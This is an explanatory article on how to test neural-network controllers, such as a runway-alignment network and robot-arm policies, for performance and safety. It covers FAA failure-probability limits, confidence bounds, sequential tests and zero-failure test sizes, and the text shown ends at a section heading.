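# Testing learned controllers statistically: does it work, and is it safe?

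## What separates a controller that works from one that is safe?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature and switches a boiler on or off. Engineers traditionally wrote the rule connecting measurements to commands by hand. A learned controller, often a neural network, gets its rule from training on data or simulated experience. Such controllers can control aircraft, cars, robot arms and insulin pumps. Reading the program rarely reveals what it will do in a given situation, so the case for trusting it depends heavily on tests and the statistics of those tests.

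Anyone who wants to put a learned controller into service has to show that it does its job and that it causes no unacceptable harm. A controller can do its job and still be dangerous, or fail at its job and hurt nobody, so safety is only sometimes a stricter version of the same test, though people often treat it that way. The two claims can also require amounts of testing that differ by many orders of magnitude.

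### A network that steers by camera

Several research groups have worked on the same small example, a neural network that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a runway. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, designed the network for taxiing. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, used the design for a harder and so far hypothetical task, aligning an aircraft with the runway as it rolls to a stop after touchdown, for instance when the pilots are incapacitated. Researchers at GE carried out this second study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

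Software reduces each camera picture to 128 numbers before passing it to the network. It crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to 128 by 256 grey pixels, divides these into 128 squares and keeps the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each square. The network uses the resulting 8 by 16 grid to estimate the aircraft's crosstrack position *d*, which is its distance to the left or right of the centre line, and its heading angle *θ*, which is the angle between its long axis and that line. Julian and colleagues use a simple proportional rule to convert the two estimates into a rudder command, while Paul and colleagues leave that step to the flight management system and the autopilot.

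The rudder moves, the aircraft turns, and the next picture is different. Controller and machine together form a closed loop, in which each action changes what the camera records next. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) models the aircraft's half of the loop by its position, heading and steering angle. The standard equations for a steered vehicle, over a short time step Δt, are

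*d* (next) = *d* + *v* Δt sin *θ*

*θ* (next) = *θ* + (*v*/*L*) Δt tan *φ*

where *v* is the speed (5 m/s, a slow taxi), *L* is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m) and *φ* is the steering angle. A heading error of 2 degrees, if nothing corrects it for ten seconds, carries the aircraft about 1.7 m sideways. Usually something does correct it, because the offset shows up in the following pictures. A mistake on one picture may therefore vanish within a second. It may also push the aircraft into a position where the pictures look unlike anything in the training data, and then the mistakes feed on each other.

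A tester cannot distinguish these outcomes by measuring accuracy on still pictures. The natural unit of evidence is the trial, which is one complete run of the closed loop, real or simulated, scored at the end. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives a scoring rule for a closely related network. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line at all times. For trials that began up to 8 m off the line, the researchers relaxed this to require the aircraft to come within 1.5 m during the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ended.

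Trials also need the right mixture of situations. The operating distribution is how often each situation, such as night, a wet runway or a crosswind, occurs in real use. The errors that Paul and colleagues report for networks with different training show how much the mixture matters. Each number below is the mean squared error of the two outputs taken together, so lower is better.

| Training pictures | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
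|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network chosen for study was trained on all four conditions, and its error at night is four to six times its error by day. If an airline made one landing in twenty after dark and spread the rest evenly over the three daytime conditions, its average error would be about 3.9. An airline that made half its landings after dark would average 9.5 with the same network.

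Even so, these numbers don't establish that the controller works or that it is safe. They come from still images in a flight simulator. They also combine an error in metres with an error in degrees, so a reader can't tell from them how far an aircraft would stray from the centre line.

### Two criteria, four verdicts

A controller's intended function is the job it is meant to do. A performance criterion sets a threshold for how well or how often the controller performs that function, such as "the aircraft stays within 1.5 m of the centre line in at least 95% of landings". A safety criterion limits how often events of a given severity may occur, such as "the aircraft leaves the runway no more than once in a billion flight hours". In that example, leaving the runway is the unsafe event, and the failure probability is the chance of it happening per trial, hour or mile under the operating distribution.

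*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* lists two safety properties, that the aircraft will not leave the runway and that it will move towards the centre. The second is better treated as a test of whether the controller works, because an aircraft that stays three metres from the centre of a wide runway has missed its target without hurting anyone.

A controller can meet or miss each criterion separately, so four combinations are possible. A network that keeps the aircraft on the centre line in nearly every landing, and leaves the runway no more often than the limit allows, works and is safe. Suppose another network keeps the aircraft on the centre line in 9,999 landings out of 10,000, but in the other one mistakes the edge of a turn-off for the centre line and follows it at speed. It works by any reasonable performance criterion, but it is unsafe.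 A network that never produces an output is useless but harmless if a pilot is steering. A network trained only on morning pictures would probably be both useless and dangerous if it steered alone at night.

The useless network is harmless because a pilot is at the controls. Without a pilot, the same lack of output could lead to an accident. Whether a performance failure is also unsafe therefore depends on what else can do the job at that moment, which can't be determined by testing the controller alone.

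### Where US aircraft law draws the line

American law on large passenger aircraft makes a similar division. The central provision is section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). The FAA revised it in a final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September.

Paragraph (a)(1) covers equipment that the regulations require and any other equipment "whose improper functioning would reduce safety". All of it must perform as intended under the conditions in which the airplane operates. Paragraph (a)(2) covers everything else on board. Whether functioning normally or abnormally, that equipment must not harm the airplane or its occupants, or disturb the safety-relevant equipment. The FAA says it can therefore approve such equipment even if it may not perform as intended.

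The FAA's guidance on complying with the section, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives passenger entertainment systems and in-flight telephones as examples. A film that won't play is an inconvenience, but the manufacturer has to rule out a screen catching fire or exposing a passenger to high voltage. A fairly simple engineering judgement about the installation is usually enough. The FAA may expect formal testing or analysis if a failing entertainment system might give off electromagnetic interference that disrupts equipment the airplane relies on.

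The same revision changed section 25.1301, which used to require that installed equipment function properly. That requirement no longer applies to equipment the airplane does not need for safe operation, but each item must still be "of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function".

Boeing and two trade associations asked the FAA to limit the duty to perform to equipment "whose function is necessary for safe operation of the airplane". The FAA refused because the change would have excluded systems whose failure affects safety. An alert pilot doesn't need the runway network, for example, but a wrong steering command from it could still send the aircraft onto the grass, so it has to work under the wording that the FAA kept.

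### How rare is rare enough

Paragraph (b) of section 25.1309 is a full safety criterion because it ties how often a failure may occur to how severe it is. The law states these limits in words, which section 25.4 defines. The FAA's advisory circular supplies the numbers and the "minor" category.

| Severity | Effect | Permitted frequency in words | Per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
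| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable: likely at least once in the life of each airplane | 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work, possibly injuries | Remote: unlikely on any one airplane, but may happen several times across a number of airplanes of the type | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote: perhaps a few times in the life of the whole type | 1 in 10 million or less |
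| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of the whole type | 1 in 1 billion or less |

The hourly figures are averages over complete flights. An engineer calculates them by dividing the probability of the failure during a typical flight by the length of that flight. An aircraft lands once per flight, so if flights last two hours on average, one in a billion per hour becomes two in a billion per landing. The network that goes astray once in 10,000 landings would exceed that limit by a factor of 50,000. Confirming the limit by flying and counting failures is infeasible, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

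The figure of one in a billion comes from rough estimates, which the FAA traces to the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared limit proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours.

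The FAA has kept the number because aircraft built this way have been acceptably safe in service, but it does not treat the number as a target for accident rates or as proof of safety. A calculation under the limit is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur. In addition to the frequency limit, paragraph (b) forbids any catastrophe that results from a single failure. Much of the safety record behind the number therefore comes from backups and other fail-safe design, so a learned controller cannot be assumed to be as safe just because it meets the same number on paper.

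### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Hourly failure rates suit parts that wear out or break at known rates. They fit software badly, because a flaw in a program is there from the first day. A working group that grew out of an FAA workshop in December 2015 instead looked for a short list of properties that would justify approving any product for use on an aircraft. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), a NASA memorandum, explains the three properties the group chose.

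Holloway summarizes intent, correctness and innocuity as requiring that a product is specified properly, does the right things and does no wrong things. Intent means that the written specification correctly and completely captures what stakeholders want from the product, including what regulations and the safety assessment demand. Correctness means that the product does what the specification requires under all foreseeable operating conditions, including abnormal ones. Innocuity means that any part of the product not required by the specification has no impact that would compromise the safety assessment.

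Correctness and innocuity correspond only partly to performance and safety. Staying on the runway is a matter of safety, but it is also something the stakeholders want, so it belongs in the written record, and a network that leaves the runway lacks correctness. Innocuity concerns anything in the product that nobody asked for. Holloway says these extras exist because engineers reuse components that do more than the new job needs, and because decisions made during development add requirements of their own.

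A product can have innocuity without correctness. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* describes a case that comes close, a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The assessment established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because of doubts about how representative the data were. For a seat-back screen, section 25.1309 would require little more than innocuity. Holloway wants intent, correctness and innocuity all shown before approval. He considers an exception only for innocuity, which a product that cannot possibly affect safety might not have to show, although he adds that showing it would then be trivial. He also concedes that nobody has conclusively demonstrated that the three properties are enough.

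### The three properties and the runway network

Paul and colleagues apply the scheme to the runway network, beginning with a hazard assessment that rates both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic. In this job, a network that gives no output is no longer harmless, so safety depends partly on performance.

Intent requires engineers to get the requirements right and choose training data that suit the conditions the aircraft will meet. The study's sample requirement is that the network shall compute the angle between the aircraft's centre line and the runway's during approach and landing. It sets no tolerance, so a tester could not say whether an error of half a degree passes or fails. A performance criterion like Boeing's 1.5 m is still needed.

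To check that the finished network is correct, developers must verify it on data they did not use to develop it. Otherwise, it may do well on the test pictures and poorly elsewhere. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* gives the same advice and calls for evidence about every defined operating scenario.

Innocuity is hard to establish for a neural network. In a conventional program, an engineer can check which requirement a block of code serves and, if it serves none, delete it or study what it might do. No one can pick out a few of the runway network's 32 hidden units as the part that computes the angle and call the rest surplus. Paul and colleagues therefore examine the network's behaviours instead of its parts. They count any behaviour that could contribute to an unacceptable impact as a failure condition. Each failure condition then needs a remedy, either in the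 requirements on the network or in the equipment that receives its output. If the list of failure conditions is complete and each has a remedy, no harmful behaviour is left unaddressed.

For example, they require training data that include all known variations of image noise and distortion. To guard against a network simply giving a wrong answer, they use three cameras, each with its own network, and require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

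The weak point is that the list may be incomplete. Real operating conditions have no clear bounds, and Paul and colleagues admit that it is hard to prove they have found every failure condition. The FAA also treats several failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and the three networks could easily err together if they had similar training and faced the same dark runway.

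The study also leaves open how to assign a failure probability to a neural network, as engineers routinely do for a sensor. Without that probability, they cannot check the network against the one-in-a-billion figure.

### Harm with nothing broken

A network can give a wrong answer on an ordinary picture even when the camera and computer are working and the network is computing exactly the function it learned. Paul and colleagues call this acceptable behaviour for a neural network, but still have to list it as a failure condition because of what it can lead to.

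The car industry has a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"). Daw and Holloway describe it as addressing risks that arise from inadequate specifications or the limits of the operating environment while the system works correctly within its design limits. For example, an emergency brake might not react to a lorry lying on its side because its designers never considered that case. The car would then hit the lorry even though every part worked as designed.

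Daw and Holloway match this idea to innocuity. The match is loose, since a specification that omits overturned lorries is a defect of intent. Holloway notes that the aviation industry already calls it a failure when a product does not do what people intended, even if the mistake is in the written record. A pump's maker can measure its failure rate on a test bench, but the runway network fails as often as the aircraft meets situations that the closed loop handles badly. Its failure probability can therefore double when the airline adds night flights, even if the network stays the same.

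## How many trials show that a learned controller does its job?

A performance criterion such as "within 1.5 m of the centre line in at least 95% of landings" sets a limit on a long-run rate, but testers see only a sample of landings. If the runway network stays within 1.5 m in 48 of 50 trial landings, its observed rate is 96%, but a network with a true rate of only 90% would do at least that well about one time in nine. Ruling out such luck can take from a handful of trials to many hundreds, depending mainly on how close the true rate is to the threshold.

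Statisticians express what test data supports as a confidence bound, a limit computed by a method that is right at least a stated share of the time, usually 95%. If testers used a 95% method on many different controllers, at least 95% of the bounds would be correct.

### Counting successes

Suppose every trial ends in success or failure, the success probability *p* is the same each time, and no trial influences another. The number of successes in *n* trials then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly *i* successes is C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* trials succeed. Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson bound exact because it uses this distribution without approximation.

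Take a controller that succeeds in 45 trials out of 50. If its true success rate were 90%, it would score 45 or more 62% of the time. At a true rate of 85% the chance falls to 22%, and at 80% to 4.8%. It equals 5% at a true rate of 80.1%, so that is the lower bound with 95% confidence. In general, for *k* successes, the lower bound is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summing from *i* = *k* to *n*.

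The tester can therefore claim a success rate of at least 80%, but not 85%, although the controller succeeded in 90% of the trials. A two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, runs from 78.2% to 96.7%. That range includes 95%, so these fifty trials don't show whether the controller meets a 95% criterion.

### Averaging scores

Many jobs allow degrees of success. A landing could score the share of time that the aircraft spent within 1.5 m of the centre line, for example. If scores always lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of *n* independent trials is likely to stray from the true mean *μ*:

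P(|average − *μ*| ≥ *r*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nr*²)

The proof rests on a fact about any score *X* in that range: the mean of exp(*s*(*X* − *μ*)) is at most exp(*s*²/8), whatever the number *s*. Independence allows these factors to be multiplied across trials. Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds *a* times its mean with probability at most 1/*a*, then caps the chance of an average at least *r* too high at exp(−*snr* + *ns*²/8). Choosing *s* = 4*r* makes this smallest, at exp(−2*nr*²), and the factor of 2 covers averages that are too low. Setting the right-hand side equal to *d*, the permitted chance of error, gives the number of trials:

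*n* = ln(2/*d*) / (2*r*²)

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this is 3.689/0.005, or 738 trials after rounding up. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to 2,952.

The formula does not account for how the scores are spread, so it has to cover the worst case, in which half the trials score 0 and half score 1. This is wasteful for plain successes and failures, as the following figures show for a controller that succeeds in 90% of its trials.

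| Trials | Successes | Exact 95% interval | Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55.5% to 99.7% | ±43 points |
| 20 | 18 | 68.3% to 98.8% | ±30 points |
| 50 | 45 | 78.2% to 96.7% | ±19 points |
| 100 | 90 | 82.4% to 95.1% | ±14 points |
| 200 | 180 | 85.0% to 93.8% | ±10 points |

Hoeffding's inequality also needs the measured values to have a known minimum and maximum. Distance from the centre line has no obvious maximum, so a tester who averages distances has to cap them. With a cap of 10 m, an aircraft that ends up 60 m from the centre line counts the same as one that strays 10 m.

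### What the formulas take for granted

Both methods assume that the trials are independent and that the tester draws them from the operating distribution. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) gives an example of each assumption causing trouble. His example for the second comes from tests of four learned controllers on a robot arm that moves objects such as spoons and batteries from one bin to another. He varied the positions of the camera and the destination bin. With the camera and bin on the same side, a controller called GR00T completed 57.8% of its work and one called OpenPI 51.1%. With them on opposite sides, GR00T fell to 35.6% and OpenPI only to 45.0%. Each controller had about 60 runs in each arrangement, too few to be sure which was better in either one. Still, a laboratory that always kept its camera on one side could run thousands of trials and get a very precise estimate of performance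 with the camera there, but not of performance across the controller's operating conditions.

Each of those runs contained an average of about 4.4 attempts to place an object. Attempts in the same run share a starting scene, lighting and camera position, so they tend to go well or badly together. Arkhangelskiy estimated that, for his comparisons, this reduced the information from the attempts by a factor of about 2.25. An average run therefore gave only about as much information as two independent attempts, and treating every attempt as independent would make the interval too narrow.

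### Stopping early

The Clopper-Pearson calculation also assumes that the tester chose the number of trials in advance. Suppose a controller has to beat a success rate of 80%, and its true rate is exactly 80%. A test that requires at least 45 successes in 50 trials wrongly passes it 4.8% of the time. If the controller fails, the tester might run 50 more trials and require at least 87 successes in all 100. On its own, the 100-trial test would wrongly pass the controller 4.7% of the time, but because the controller now has two chances to pass, the probability of a wrong pass rises to 7.7%. If the tester checks after every trial and continues until the controller passes, it eventually will.

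Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, simulated applying Barnard's test repeatedly as results came in. Barnard's test is a standard way to compare two success rates with a sample size fixed in advance. Used repeatedly, it produced false positives more often than the intended 5% limit.

Sequential tests let testers look at the results as they arrive. The classic one is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester names a success rate *p*₀ that would be too low and a rate *p*₁ that would be good enough. After *k* successes in *n* trials, the ratio

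Λ = (*p*₁/*p*₀)^*k* × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))^(*n* − *k*)

compares how well the two rates explain the results. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, the tester accepts the controller when Λ reaches 19, rejects it when Λ falls to 1/19, and otherwise runs another trial. If *p*₀ is 80% and *p*₁ is 90%, each success multiplies Λ by 1.125 and each failure halves it. Twenty-five straight successes are enough to pass, and five straight failures to reject. A record of 45 successes in 50 gives a ratio of only about 6, so a test still running at that point would continue.

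On average, this test needs roughly 70 trials if the true rate is 90% and 60 if it is 80%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 130. Wald's guarantee covers only controllers with a true rate of at least 90% or at most 80%. If the true rate is 85%, the test may take a long time, and either verdict is possible.

Newer methods remain valid whenever the tester decides to stop. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use one to compare an old controller with a new one, and it works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and, before each pair of trials, bets a fraction *ξ* of it that the new controller will score higher. If the scores are *r*₀ for the old controller and *r*₁ for the new one, both between 0 and 1, the stake becomes

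*X* (next) = *X* × (1 + *ξ*(*r*₁ − *r*₀))

If the new controller is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most one in twenty. A tester who waits for *X* to reach 20 before declaring the new controller better will therefore be wrong in at most 5% of such cases, however often she looks. With *ξ* fixed at one half, eight clear wins in a row would be enough to reach 20. Because the method lets her look at any time, it often needs more trials than a test designed for a known maximum number.

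### Turning a requirement into a formula

Counting successes requires a rule that scores each run without dispute. Engineers can write such rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a number at one moment, such as |*d*| < 1.5 for an aircraft less than 1.5 m from the centre line. The words "not" and "and" combine statements, and an "until" operator links one condition to another within a time window. Two other operators follow from these:

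- ◇[*a*, *b*] *φ* ("finally") means that *φ* holds at some moment between times *a* and *b*.
- □[*a*, *b*] *φ* ("always") means that *φ* holds at every moment between them.

Boeing's relaxed rule for the taxiing network gave the aircraft ten seconds to reach the 1.5 m band and then required it to stay there. This is written as □[10, *T*] (|*d*| < 1.5), where *T* is the end of the run.

Statistical model checking combines such a formula with simulation. Software draws a random starting state, simulates the closed loop, and records whether the run satisfies the formula. A statistical test then decides whether the probability of satisfying the formula is above or below a threshold. The size of the neural network affects how long each simulation takes, but not how many are needed. Ghosh, Hobbs and colleagues make a similar point in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous System Controllers Under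 Timing Uncertainties*, about a model car whose steering software sometimes misses its deadlines. They test a proposed limit on how far the car strays from its path, and the number of runs they need depends only on the strength of the guarantee, not on how long each run lasts.

In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) applied statistical model checking to three simulated machines. They repeated each test 100 times and reported the average number of runs it took to reach a verdict.

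| Machine | Requirement | Layers of the network | Average runs per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | Reach the hilltop within 4, 7 or 10 seconds | 25 and 15 neurons | 2 to 160 |
| Two-legged robot | Walk a set distance in 5 seconds without falling, tilting too far or drifting sideways | 400, 400 and 6 neurons | 7 to 160 |
| Levitating magnet | Keep the accumulated position error below a limit for 5 seconds | Seven hidden layers of 5 neurons | 3 to 330 |

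A test needs the fewest runs when the true probability of success is far from the threshold. When the car had only four seconds and the threshold was 90%, two failed runs were usually enough to decide that it fell short, since a car that succeeded 90% of the time would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time. The magnet took 330 runs when the threshold was 50% and its true probability of success was apparently not much higher.

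The car reached the hilltop within four seconds from fewer than 30% of its random starts, within seven seconds from 30–60%, and within ten seconds from 60–90%. The paper's summary treats the ten-second case as meeting the 90% threshold. But its algorithm tests whether the probability is *below* the threshold, and the car's chances improve with more time only if the results are read that way.

The stopping rule has a more serious problem. Zarei and colleagues calculate a Clopper-Pearson error probability after each batch of runs and stop when it is low enough. Repeated checking of this kind invalidates a fixed-size test, yet they claim the full confidence level in their theorem. In the worst case, 92 of the 100 repetitions agreed with the majority verdict, against a target of 95%. That shortfall could be due to chance, but the majority could also be wrong, especially when the true probability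 is very close to the threshold.

Zarei and colleagues used the same method to test reaching a goal (the car), safety (the robot) and control performance (the magnet). The calculation is the same whatever the formula describes. But the robot's formula combines a performance requirement, walking far enough, with a safety requirement, not falling over. A failed run could mean either a short walk or a fall, and the final percentage doesn't distinguish them. Writing two formulas and checking both on the same simulations would take almost no extra work.

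### How close to the best possible?

A 70% success rate may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how hard the task is. Deep statistical model checking, a variant introduced in 2020, therefore measures how risky a network is separately from how close it comes to the best possible policy, or rule for choosing actions.

Its standard example is Racetrack, a simple problem in which a car on a grid has to reach the goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. At each step the network chooses how to accelerate or brake, and with some probability the command has no effect. The track and the random command failures form a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every available action. Once the network chooses every action, the outcome depends only on chance, and simulation can estimate how often the car crashes.

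To find out how much of that risk comes from the network, the researchers remove it and compute the lowest crash probability that any policy could achieve. If a network crashes in 10% of runs and the best policy in 9%, more training can hardly help, but if the best policy crashes in only 1%, most of the risk comes from the network. This calculation has to consider every state of the model, so it is feasible only for tracks of moderate size, whereas the simulations also work on much larger ones. The researchers found that some networks were highly unsafe even though the usual measures of training progress did not show it.

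### Robot arms in 2025 and 2026

Much of the current work on performance testing concerns robot manipulation, in which a learned controller uses an arm and a gripper or hand for tasks such as folding a towel or putting a carrot on a plate. Roboticists call such a controller a policy. Samples are small because someone usually has to put the objects back after every trial.

The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) covers 113 papers that present methods, 89 of which report experiments on real robots. Nineteen of those 89 don't give the number of trials. Thirty-nine give a number for each task or condition, most often 10, with a median of 15. Arkhangelskiy looked at 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 on controllers that follow written instructions, and found mostly 10 to 20 trials per condition and no confidence intervals. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual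 number at 20 to 30.

Samples of this size give wide intervals. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the interval for every possible result out of ten, using the Wilson method, a common approximation whose intervals are usually a little narrower than Clopper-Pearson intervals. Nine successes give an interval of 60% to 98%. Even for 20 successes in 20 trials, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) puts the lower limit at only 83.2%. *SHAPE* (2026) pools three tasks with 20 trials each and reports exact intervals for the 60 trials. Pooling narrows the intervals, but they describe only the average over the three tasks.

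Small samples are enough when the difference between controllers is large. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), the new controller assembled a gear in 25 of 30 trials, and the next best succeeded in 11. The confidence intervals for their success rates, 66% to 93% and 22% to 55%, do not overlap. For differences under 10 points, *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials per task, which gives a margin of about 10 points either way for a success rate near 50%. That recommendation is optimistic, because the margin on a difference is wider, combining the uncertainty of two success rates.

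Experiments with STEP, a sequential test that Snyder and colleagues introduced in 2025, show that small differences in success rate can take many more trials to detect than large ones. Before the first trial, the tester sets a maximum number of trials and spreads the permitted 5% chance of error evenly over them. A computer then works out which pairs of success counts justify stopping at each point. In a towel-folding task, one version of a controller succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a version with more training in 92%. STEP and two older sequential methods each needed 17 to 23 trials per version to tell them apart. In another task, a controller put a carrot on a plate in 68% of trials when distracting objects were rare and in 59% when they were more common. After 100 trials in each condition, none of the methods could decide whether that drop was real. The researchers estimate that if those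 were the true rates, a reliable answer would require setting the maximum at about 500 trials.

Scoring partial progress can make a comparison quicker. Snyder and colleagues applied their betting method to data from five long tasks, with 50 real trials of each of two controllers per task. The method found a difference between the controllers on two tasks when trials were scored pass or fail, and on four when each completed step earned credit. However, a controller that gets further on average does not necessarily finish more often, and the user may care only about finished jobs.

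Those data come from the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), one of the most careful evaluations so far. Its staff ran each controller 50 times per task and condition on real robots and usually 200 times in simulation. They ran the competing controllers in random order from matched starting scenes, and the people judging the real trials did not know which controller was running. A second group rechecked about a quarter of the real trials and disagreed on success or failure in 2.3% of them, and confidence intervals do not account for such judging errors.

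Ranking many controllers is harder because ten controllers make 45 pairs, and each comparison could be wrong. Badithela and colleagues keep the chance of any wrong ordering below a chosen limit and direct new trials to the pairs where they are most needed. Their method took up to 50% fewer real trials than earlier rigorous methods. Picking the best performer from test results also overstates its success rate. *SuperSuit* (2026) reports the best of three saved versions of each controller and acknowledges this bias.

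Leading general-purpose AI models can now control robots, and comparisons between them have the same limits. In *LEAF* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50.0% of 120 task instances and Claude Opus 5.5 in 47.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 120 instances are 40 tasks in three variants each, so they provide less information than 120 independent trials would.

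### What a good result leaves out

Most of these studies compare controllers, and the better one may still be bad at the job. The best controller in Arkhangelskiy's study took about seven times as long per object as a person operating the same arm remotely. The Toyota researchers chose tasks hard enough to bring success rates near 50%, where differences are easiest to see, so their percentages are weak evidence of how the robots would do in a kitchen. To show that a controller does its job, a tester has to run trials that resemble real use and compare the lower confidence bound with a criterion fixed in advance.

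A success rate counts every failure the same, whether or not it was dangerous. In one of the Toyota simulations, a robot that was supposed to turn a cup upside down never left its starting position in 89 of 200 runs. Those failures posed little danger. In Arkhangelskiy's study, a controller called SmolVLA triggered a safety stop in 12.2% of its runs and one called ACT in none, although ACT dropped objects outside the work area slightly more often. Anyone choosing a robot to work beside people would want to know about the safety stops, which a success rate does not show.

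Recording unsafe events separately solves only part of the problem, because a performance test usually has too few trials to show that they are rare. By the rule for tests without failures, fifty trials with no unsafe event show with 95% confidence only that the probability of one is below about 6% per trial. A runway network that left the runway in 5.8% of landings would still complete fifty landings without doing so about one time in twenty.

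## How many failure-free trials would show that it is safe?

The 6% limit for the runway network comes from a zero-failure test, which a controller passes only if no unsafe event occurs in a number of trials fixed in advance. If the failure probability is *p* and the trials are independent, the controller gets through one trial safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester chooses *n* so that a controller with a failure probability of *p* or worse would pass at most 5% of the time:

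(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

If the controller passes, we can then claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below *p*. When *p* is small, the required number of trials is very nearly 3/*p*.

| Claimed limit | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed if one failure is allowed | Time for the failure-free trials at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
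| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 342 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion | 342,000 years |

The bottom row is the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight hour. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need 342 years to confirm it. The limit for major failures, one in 100,000 hours, is feasible to confirm, since 35 aircraft could complete the required 300,000 hours in a year of continuous flight. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about half as many trials again, whereas showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many.

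The third column gives the number of trials needed if one failure is allowed. The chance of seeing *at most one* failure must then be 5% or less, which takes 4.74/*p* trials, 58% more than if no failures are allowed. That figure holds only if the tester decided to allow one failure before the test began, because extending a test after a failure gives a bad controller a second chance to pass.

### The cost to the developer

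A zero-failure test protects the public but rejects many controllers that are safer than the developer claims. A controller whose failure probability is exactly at the claimed limit fails the test 95% of the time. A controller twice as safe as the claim passes only 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe passes 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a controller needs a failure probability about 58 times lower than the claimed limit, which is about one in 58,000 if the claimed limit is one in 1,000.

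Allowing one failure makes the test 58% longer but easier for a good controller to pass. To pass 95% of the time, the controller needs a failure rate only about 13 times lower than the claimed limit. Longer tests that allow more failures reduce this margin further. A developer who can run only the shortest test should expect good controllers to fail it often, and a failed test is weak evidence that the controller's failure rate exceeds the limit.

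### Waiting for failures

The case against testing for the strictest limits is older than today's learned controllers. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made it about conventional programs. The inputs that trigger a program's flaws arrive unpredictably, so even software failures can have a probability. If each input causes a failure with probability *p* and the program handles *K* inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

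1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*Kpt*)

They used a requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than one per billion hours. The standard check is life testing, in which copies of the system run under real conditions and testers record when they fail. For a system that just meets the requirement, the expected wait for the first failure is as follows:

| Copies on test | Expected wait |
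|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such a test must run until at least one failure occurs, but stopping at the first leaves a large chance of a wrong verdict. Butler and Finelli also worked out a more reliable test, with a 5% chance of rejecting a system that meets the requirement and about a 1% chance of accepting one that is ten times worse. That test must run until three failures occur, which would take about three million hours, or more than three centuries, with 10,000 copies.

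They found one exception. A system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so this approach saves no time for them. It might save time for an emergency shutdown system, which is rarely called on to act.

### Fixing bugs and extrapolating

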